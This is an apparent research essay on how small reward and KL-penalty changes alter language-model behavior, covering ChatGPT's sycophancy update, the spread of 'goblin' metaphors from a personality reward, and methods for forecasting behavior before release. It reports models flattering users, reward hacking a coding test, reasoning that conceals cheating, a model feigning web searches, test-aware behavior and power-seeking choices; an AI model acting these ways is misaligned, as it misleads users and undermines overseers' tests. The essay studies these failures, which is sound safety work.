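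The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already has. It also requires detecting when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, since otherwise it would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Any real detector makes mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit during training.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing power, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They didn't test either version. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward and then selecting the best of several responses.

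### Promised changes and later tests

After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give expert testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback to put heavy weight on long-term user satisfaction.

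Most of these measures make it easier to catch a bad update. Neither account includes a commitment to separate the effects of combined training changes, for example with a factorial test.

By August 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy by scoring how sycophantic its responses to realistic conversations were and using the score as a reward signal. In an offline test where lower is better, OpenAI reports a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users than with GPT-4o.

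Those comparisons use a later version of GPT-4o than the withdrawn update, so they don't measure how sycophantic that update was. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, some of the improvement may be specific to that grader.

OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations that include one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, covers emotional reliance, mental health, self-harm and hallucinations but includes no sycophancy evaluation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance and made misleading claims in coding tasks at a quarter of the rate. A model could do well on all these tests and still overpraise a user's bad business plan.

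Offline and online results also conflicted for the August 2026 release. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. Those experiments measured the undesirable behavior itself, while the April 2025 A/B test had measured only whether users liked the model.

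Independent testing also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each on themes such as conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience. Another language model played the user, and two research assistants graded each reply. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behavior (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions) per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back against the user. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviors.

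The results also depended on how and when the researchers accessed the models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API, the interface for software developers, as in the chat interface. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart, the behavior reversed completely. An outside tester could easily mistake such an unannounced change for the effect of a new release.

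Evidence on other companies' models is less encouraging. The Stanford researchers also tested 11 models from several developers on real requests for advice. According to Lee, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on about 2,000 stories where most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that another Stanford study tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

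## How a minor style reward spread goblins through ChatGPT

OpenAI never isolated which training change made GPT-4o flatter its users, but a year later it traced another unwanted habit to a single reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) reports that a reward meant for one optional personality had led ChatGPT to start putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but it reached users who had never chosen that personality and grew over several generations of models.

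### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked staff to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no base rate, so the words could have started at one response in 100,000 or one in 1,000.

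Mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT's personalities work partly through system prompts, and the prompt for Nerdy called for a nerdy, playful mentor who avoids taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

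PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* and Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) give figures from OpenAI's chart of how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Professional, Efficient | Little change or a decrease |

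These figures suggest that the Nerdy prompt alone was not responsible. If they are rates per response, and goblin mentions grew about as much in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic as they did under Default, then Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses. Most of the 78-fold gap would have developed after GPT-5.2.

### Comparing outputs with and without the words

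OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding tool, to examine responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, OpenAI compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither, and checked which reward signals scored the first group higher. Comparing within a task matters because responses to a question about a fantasy game naturally mention goblins more often, and may earn unusual scores for unrelated reasons.

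The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI calls the difference in average score between the two groups "uplift". By the covariance formula, the sign of the uplift shows which way a reward pushes a habit, so an audit like this can detect the push while the habit is still rare. Predicting how far the reward will push the habit also requires the size of the uplift, the rate and β. OpenAI published only the share of datasets in which the uplift was positive.

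A reward unrelated to creature words would score the creature responses higher in about half the datasets. With 21 datasets, the fewest that could give 76.2%, it would score them higher in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time if the datasets were independent. A coincidence is more likely than that, because OpenAI picked this signal out of several for looking unusual. But the clustering of creature mentions in Nerdy responses is separate evidence that the same reward was responsible.

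The comparison doesn't establish that the words themselves raised the reward. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in otherwise identical responses, then scoring them again, would separate the effect of the word from that of the style. The word would spread in either case, since training reinforces whatever accompanies high scores, but a penalty on that word alone would leave the rest of the style in place. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

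Someone also has to suspect a behavior before an audit can look for it. The commentary *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved one searchable noun. A change in formatting, or in how often a model calls its tools, would be much harder to spot. It speculates that such hidden spread is more common than the visible kind, which is plausible but untested.

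A small test can miss a verbal habit, even one that is easy to find with a word search. The model-comparison site Arena had reported a rise in creature words across GPT models in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written after that report but before OpenAI's explanation, asked five GPT models what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, ten times each. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The post took this and similar results as evidence against human feedback training as the cause. But if a habit appears in 1% of responses, a set of ten samples will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time, and a question about fantasy doesn't test whether models use goblins as metaphors when answering questions about other subjects.

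### The unpublished size of the reward

OpenAI says it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it hasn't published the reward's weight, its scores or β. The reward was minor in scope because it applied to a style that few responses used, but its numerical size is unknown. OpenAI also didn't report training the same model with the reward at several weights, so the case can't show how much the habit would have changed if the weight had been 10% lower.

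The exact solution gives a rough estimate of the reward advantage that could have caused the increase. An increase of 3,881% is a factor of about 40, which for a rare habit requires a total reward advantage of 3.7 times β, or 0.37 at β = 0.1 and 0.0037 at β = 0.001. This assumes one run trained to its optimum from a reference model that had the habit at GPT-5.2's rate, but the real increase may have built up over several stages.

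### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training both with and without that prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

This spread is possible because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word equally in all contexts, the word's rate grows by about the same factor in each. For example, the rate might go from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.11% without it. The odds grow elevenfold in both cases, but a test that measures the change in percentage points would detect the first increase and probably miss the second.

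In actual use, by contrast, goblin mentions rose fortyfold for Nerdy but only 64% for Default. Part of the gap could come from Default users who really were asking about goblins, since there was no reason for those mentions to increase. But to explain the whole gap, the habit would have to account for under 2% of Default's goblin mentions in GPT-5.2, which seems low given the 175% rise after GPT-5.1. The habit probably spread less evenly among users than in the training samples, and it seems not to have reached the Professional and Efficient personalities.

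Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models on responses that always mentioned goblins, sometimes with a persona prompt, which gives the model a character to play, and sometimes with no system prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins with the same persona prompt and with others.

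| Goblin training | Same persona prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training with a persona prompt barely affected the model's behavior under other prompts. After the earlier training, the same step raised goblin mentions under other prompts by 22 percentage points. A developer could therefore find that a style reward affects only the intended persona in one model but spreads to other prompts in the next. The experiment is only a partial analogy to ChatGPT, because the models learned directly from examples full of goblins, which has a much stronger effect than a reward that happens to favor them.

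Across four behaviors and 15 training prompts, habits also tended to stay more confined when the prompt's persona put the model in an internal state further from its usual one. The correlation was 0.72 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zhao and colleagues also limited the habit's spread with a KL penalty. They applied it to responses written without a system prompt, rather than to responses to the training prompts as is usual, to discourage changes to the model's ordinary behavior. They trained the goblin habit under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which it normally spreads widely to other prompts. With the penalty, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in the Qwen model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the Llama model. The rate under the training prompt did not fall.

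In a reinforcement-learning experiment that varied the penalty's coefficient, the Qwen model could earn full reward by exploiting a flaw in a coding test. Without the penalty, it did so in 42–55% of responses, depending on the prompt. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, the rate averaged over three seeds never exceeded 0.7%, except under a prompt that invited the exploit. The smallest penalty produced nearly all of the effect, and raising it a hundredfold mainly made the model less accurate.

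### Reused outputs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes how reusing a model's responses as supervised fine-tuning data can create a feedback loop. A reward for playful style favors some responses that contain a verbal tic, so the model writes the tic more often. Some of those responses then become training data, and the next round of training starts from a model already more inclined to use it.

The loop can make a habit grow even if nobody changes the reward. Suppose a reward triples the odds of a word that appears in 0.1% of responses. Every new model would end up at 0.3% if it started from the same 0.1%. But if each model starts from the previous model's rate because of reused data, the rate rises to 0.3%, 0.9% and then 2.6% over three generations. Measuring the reward's effect in only the first training run would show a rise of just 0.2 percentage points.

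OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

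This shows that the habit could outlast the feature it came from. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, because GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning may have included the Nerdy reward as well as the contaminated data. Training one version on filtered data with the Nerdy reward, and another on the contaminated data without it, would separate the two causes, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

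For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the creature references.

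Prompts can also fail to suppress trained behavior. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, it still accepted 26% of them under a system prompt that told it to refuse, up from none before the training. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's deeper fix worked in later models, because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases as of October 2026.

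### Why the reward favored creatures

OpenAI's account explains how the habit spread but not why a reward for nerdiness favored goblins. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed by Northeastern Global News, suggests that a model may pursue a very narrow version of what its developers mean by "nerdy". That explains why the model would exploit the reward's preference for goblins, but not where the preference came from. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. OpenAI hasn't said whether people or a model supplied the judgments behind the Nerdy reward.

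ChatGPT may have used these words before the reward was introduced. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT conversations dating back to GPT-4o, and had first taken them for deliberate imitation of humor on Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. An earlier origin would fit the theory, in which training multiplies the odds of things the reference model already writes. It would not explain why the reward scored those words highly, and without knowing that, OpenAI can't easily tell whether its next reward for playful writing will favor them too.

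## How far behavior can be predicted before release

The table compares the seven cases. Where a case covers several experiments, it shows the one with the clearest measurement.

| Setting changed | Size of change | Behavior affected | Runs per setting | Did or could release tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on harmlessness rather than helpfulness | 0 to 1 | Harmless responses rose from 39% to 99% | 1 | They could catch the average shift, but borderline requests need their own test |
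| KL coefficient β in ordinary RLHF | 0.1 to 0.2 | Reward rose by 0.92 | Apparently 1 | They could, though loss of variety needs its own test |
| KL penalty on a coding model's reasoning | β from 0 to 0.02 | Reasoning disclosed cheating much less often | 3 for one model, 1 for another | Only a test that compares the reasoning with the code could |
| One safety reward model | Called slight, not measured | Safety and values scores shifted by an unstated amount | 1 | They could, since benchmarks showed the shift |
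| Weight on short responses | 1.0 to 0.5 | Overlong responses went from 2.1% to 2.3% | 1 | They could, since length is easy to count |
| Several parts of GPT-4o's training | Unpublished | ChatGPT flattered users more, by an unpublished amount | One release | They missed it, because none measured flattery |
| Reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality | Unpublished | Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% | No controlled runs | They missed it, but a word count could have caught it |

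The size of a change, where we know it, is a poor guide to its effect. Halving the length weight had almost no effect, while a KL penalty that made up 2–3% of the loss changed what a model disclosed about its own cheating. Most of the unwelcome surprises appeared in behavior that the training score and the main tests didn't measure.

The experiments mostly report the size of each change but rarely repeat a run. The two incidents affected a real product, but no sizes were published for them. None of the cases isolates the effect of a 10% change in a reward weight or β. In the sweeps behind the table, the smallest step between nonzero values was 14%, from β = 0.35 to 0.4, and reward changed by only 0.05.

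### From brittleness to unpredictability

If training is this brittle, the next release's behavior may seem impossible to predict. The argument is that small changes can have large effects, developers combine many changes in each release, and tests cover only the behaviors that someone has listed. Xu gives ChatGPT's flattery as an example of a policy degrading unpredictably.

A large effect from a small change can still be predictable. In the flattery example with β = 0.02, the log-odds of flattery rise by 5 each time the approval weight rises by 0.1. A developer who had measured the flattery rates at weights of 0.4 and 0.5 could therefore have predicted the jump at 0.6.

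The low rate of flattery is hard to measure. A test of 1,000 responses at a weight of 0.4, where flattery is very rare, has a 47% chance of containing none, which would leave the slope unknown. A gentle slope is no easier to predict than a steep one if nobody measures it. If flattery rose by two percentage points with every release and no test counted it, the developer would be surprised by a 20-point rise after ten releases.

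Variation between random seeds limits even a well-measured forecast. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, the score for detecting bad behavior from a model's reasoning varied between seeds by as much as its average, so even a perfect forecast of that average would be of little use in predicting the next run's score.

Combining many changes makes prediction harder, but some combined effects can be predicted from the separate ones. In the three-change flattery example, a developer could have predicted the combined rate by multiplying the changes' separate effects on the odds. This works only if each change affects the odds by the same factor regardless of the others.

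The effect of a training change can depend on the rest of the recipe and on the model's size. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) computed a model's final layer with more precise arithmetic. In one training recipe, this raised the highest pass rate that training could reach from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final recipe, which included several other improvements, it made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one.

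The premise about listed behaviors fits both ChatGPT incidents well. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that static benchmarks are not enough, partly because a harmless-looking shortcut can generalize into other kinds of misbehavior. But developers can go beyond a fixed list by sampling the finished model and looking for anything new.

The argument is therefore weaker against predictions based on the finished model than against predictions based on training settings alone, because the developer can measure how the finished model behaves without knowing which setting caused that behavior.

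### Plateaus and scaling curves

In many published sweeps, the coefficient hardly matters across a wide range, such as the length weights from 0.5 to 1.0 and the hundredfold range of KL penalties in Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment. If most settings fall in such ranges, most small adjustments are harmless.

But one behavior can plateau while others keep changing. Zhao and colleagues' model became less accurate across the same range, and two of Mukobi and colleagues' runs earned similar rewards but differed greatly in the variety of their outputs.

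Reinforcement learning can also be very regular as training gets longer. Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$ to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, a run reaches 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

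The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000. The actual pass rates closely followed the prediction. Three independent runs of the same recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. When the researchers reversed one design choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it.

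*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

These curves predict how a fixed recipe will score if training continues, not how its behavior will change if a developer adjusts a weight. Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe with no KL penalty, so their tests of design choices provide little evidence about sensitivity to β.

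The curves also predict scores rather than behavior, and progress on one test doesn't guarantee progress on another. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. Two models can also pass the same coding tests but behave differently, for example when only one of them states in its reasoning that it cheated.

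### Forecasts from training data

Some methods try to predict behavior before training begins. Researchers at Anthropic introduced one such method, persona vectors, in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when processing responses that show a trait and when processing responses that show the opposite. Researchers can compare training data with the vector to predict whether the data will strengthen the trait.

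Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well persona vectors and rival methods predict the side effects of training. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and measured how training on each of 49 values changed the model's adherence to 66 values, using about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted. A good method should rate two values as similar when training on one strengthens the other.

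The best methods based on internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. A similarity score could reach at most 0.89, because it is the same in both directions, while side effects may differ. A correlation of 0.45 could help a developer choose which side effects to test for, but it is too weak to replace the tests.

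Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how much training would shift a model's behavior. Their method averages a model's internal activity over the training data, adds that average to the untrained model's activity as it answers test questions, and records how the answers change. They tested it on data that looked harmless but was designed to give a model a particular preference. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named each favorite.

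| Favorite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method came close on the two small shifts but failed on the two large ones. It underestimated the Reagan shift by 76 percentage points and predicted the wrong direction for the New York City shift. Large shifts are the ones a developer worried about brittleness needs to forecast well.

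The small errors may also understate how far off a real forecast would be. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, but a developer forecasting an unknown outcome wouldn't know which strength to use. For Reagan, predictions based on 64 training examples ranged from 9.4% to 19.6% as the strength went from 0 to 3, and fell again at the highest strength.

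The largest test of this kind, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), measures how well a forecaster can predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. It has more than 5,000 of these yes-or-no questions, built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The paper's forecaster uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehavior. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failure usually emerges and how often the model already shows it before fine-tuning.

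Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, this forecaster assigned the higher probability to the case where it emerged 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and leading language models asked directly scored between 48% and 65%. The test used five models stronger than any in the forecaster's training data, along with unseen datasets.

The forecaster's probabilities were modestly more accurate than a constant guess at the average failure rate. Their average squared error was 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so assigning every case a probability of 22% would have scored about 0.17.

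Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect open-ended behavior. When they used the forecasts to filter training data, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear. They tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning.

Their forecaster also needs someone to specify which failure to look for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a more open-ended prompt, in which a language model is given the dataset and predicts what behavior training on it would produce, including changes in style and vocabulary. Such a forecast could in principle have flagged the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

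Unlike these methods, the covariance formula takes a reward weight or β as an input, and a developer can calculate it from sampled responses and their scores. So far, experiments have mainly tested the direction of the change it predicts rather than its size.

### Forecasts from the finished model

Once training ends, developers can sample the model, but a test may still be too small to reveal a rare behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the behavior, even if it usually doesn't. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts:

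$$-\log(-\log Q(n))=c+k\log n$$

Here only one prompt in $n$ has a probability above $Q(n)$ of producing the behavior, and $c$ and $k$ come from the fit. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behavior once in a million responses, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 responses. The line then predicts a probability of 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

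Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts for those questions.

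The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts that appear in the test, only more of them. Each forecast also applies to a single trained model, so developers have to repeat the work each time they retrain.

Examples of rare behavior can also take a lot of compute to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a chosen behavior efficiently. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until enough responses show the behavior and then fine-tunes on those responses. For a behavior that occurs once in a million responses, the baseline needs about a million samples per example.

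OpenAI takes a more direct approach by replaying real conversations with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model then measured 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers applied the same grading model to real traffic to check their forecasts.

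The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predictions based on difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right 54% of the time. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5 releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Assuming that nothing would change was also a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Sizable changes in some behaviors therefore seem normal between releases, even when many others stay about the same.

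Rates also change without a new model. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one release was in use than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

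Calculator hacking also provides some evidence that developers can find problems they haven't listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehavior would have found it before release. The evidence is limited to one fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

A large simulation could also have detected the increased use of the word "goblin", if someone had compared word counts. Suppose the word appeared in 0.01% of responses before GPT-5.1 and that share then rose by 175%. In a sample of 100,000 responses, about 28 would contain the word instead of 10, while a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none in either case. A search for misbehavior might still miss the change, because a goblin metaphor isn't obviously misconduct.

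Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to notice that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, traditional tests will underestimate misbehavior.

A simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures, such as one that occurs once in 10 million. The simulation also predicts behavior only in situations like those in past conversations, so it can miss problems that arise when a model gains new tools.

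These limits matter most for severe misconduct, where a developer has to decide whether risk has risen since the last release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. One of its arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely relies on experience with earlier models, and that experience is weaker evidence if a small change in training can produce a very different model.

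Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organization METR, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review relied on Anthropic's internal report rather than new experiments, and it concerns detection in general, so it is only indirect evidence about reward weights and penalties.

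### Selection effects

The public record is a biased sample of training changes. The two ChatGPT incidents became public because something went wrong, while developers rarely describe harmless adjustments publicly. If a developer makes 40 small adjustments a year and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a visible problem, the chance of at least one incident that year is 55%, even though 98% of adjustments cause no visible problem.

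Some harmful changes also go unnoticed. A slight increase in overconfidence is harder to spot than a mention of goblins, and it could affect far more users without anyone tracing it to an update. Estimates based on known incidents may therefore overstate how likely an adjustment is to cause a visible failure and leave out less noticeable failures.

Published experiments have a different bias, because researchers tend to use their computing power on settings that work. Khatri and colleagues tested most design choices in short runs, partly because some became unstable later, and ran the stable ones for longer. They found that stable recipes scale predictably, but a developer can't use that result to estimate how often a new recipe will be stable. Mukobi and colleagues' β sweep has a similar bias, since it used settings from their best run.

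Researchers looking for fragility can overestimate it. UK AISI's coding tasks make cheating easy to study, but they can't show how often a KL penalty hides cheating in ordinary training.

Developers could correct part of this bias by publishing forecasts and results for every release, including uneventful ones. Williams and colleagues recommend putting both in system cards. Outsiders could then count how often behavior changed unexpectedly. They would also need to know what changed in training to link those changes to particular weights or penalties.

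## How to test sensitivity before release

To find out how sensitive a recipe is, a developer can train several versions of a model with slightly different settings and compare their behavior. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the settings that might change between releases.
2. Give each setting a range, based on changes that developers really make.
3. Choose the behaviors to measure, including some that no reward targets.
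4. Repeat the current recipe with different seeds to measure seed noise.
5. Train the variants.
6. Report how much each setting changes each behavior, and the worst result in the tested range.
7. Apply a release rule written before anyone saw the results.

OpenAI has described parts of this procedure. It tests training adjustments separately, evaluates the combined model, and has promised to block launches over behavior problems. It has also replayed real conversations with new models to forecast misbehavior. But no laboratory appears to have published how much the results of a release recipe vary across random seeds, a systematic test of combined settings, or a numerical limit on sensitivity. Those steps are proposals, and their methods come mostly from other fields.

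### Settings, ranges and behaviors

Besides the reward weights and β, the list should include the version of each reward model, how the code estimates KL divergence and normalizes rewards, any resets of the reference model, and the length of training.

The optimal policy depends only on the ratios of the weights to β, so three weights and β give three independent settings. Doubling all four numbers is a useful control run because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any change in behavior beyond seed noise must then come from how training approaches that policy.

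If past updates moved individual weights by up to 20% and sometimes halved β, a developer could test each weight at 20% above and below its current value, and β at half and double its current value. Studies that search for good settings often take much larger steps. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) varied four settings of the PPO algorithm on simulated robots, including the entropy bonus, which they changed by a factor of ten at each step. Steps that large can help find a workable value, but they can't measure the effect of a 20% change.

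*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls an algorithm insensitive to a setting if its performance stays nearly flat over a wide range of values, and highly sensitive if performance differs greatly within a narrow range. A developer therefore needs to test at least one value outside the planned range to check that performance stays nearly flat just beyond it.

Testing only two values per setting can also hide a nonlinear effect. In the flattery example with β = 0.02, the flattery rate is 0.07% at an approval weight of 0.4 and 10% at 0.5. A straight line between them gives 5% at 0.45, but the true rate is 0.9%. One extra run with every setting halfway between its two values can reveal nonlinearity, but not which setting is responsible.

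The tests should cover both behaviors the rewards target and behaviors they don't, such as flattery, refusals of borderline requests, variety, and agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions. To find behaviors nobody has thought of, the developer can compare how often each word, format and tool call appears in the outputs of different variants, which requires no extra training. If the comparison covers 20,000 words, about 1,000 will differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the developer should check the largest differences on fresh responses.

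Small changes are easiest to detect on prompts where the current model behaves inconsistently. Suppose a new setting raises the odds of refusal by 10.5%. A refusal rate of 50% becomes 52.5%, while a rate of 1% becomes 1.1%. Detecting the first change takes about 6,300 responses per variant, and detecting the second takes about 150,000.

### How many responses and training runs

To compare two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard formula gives the number of responses needed from each variant:

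$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A test at the 5% significance level needs about 3,800 responses per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12%. It needs about 14,700 for 10% versus 11%, but only about 110 for 10% versus 24%.

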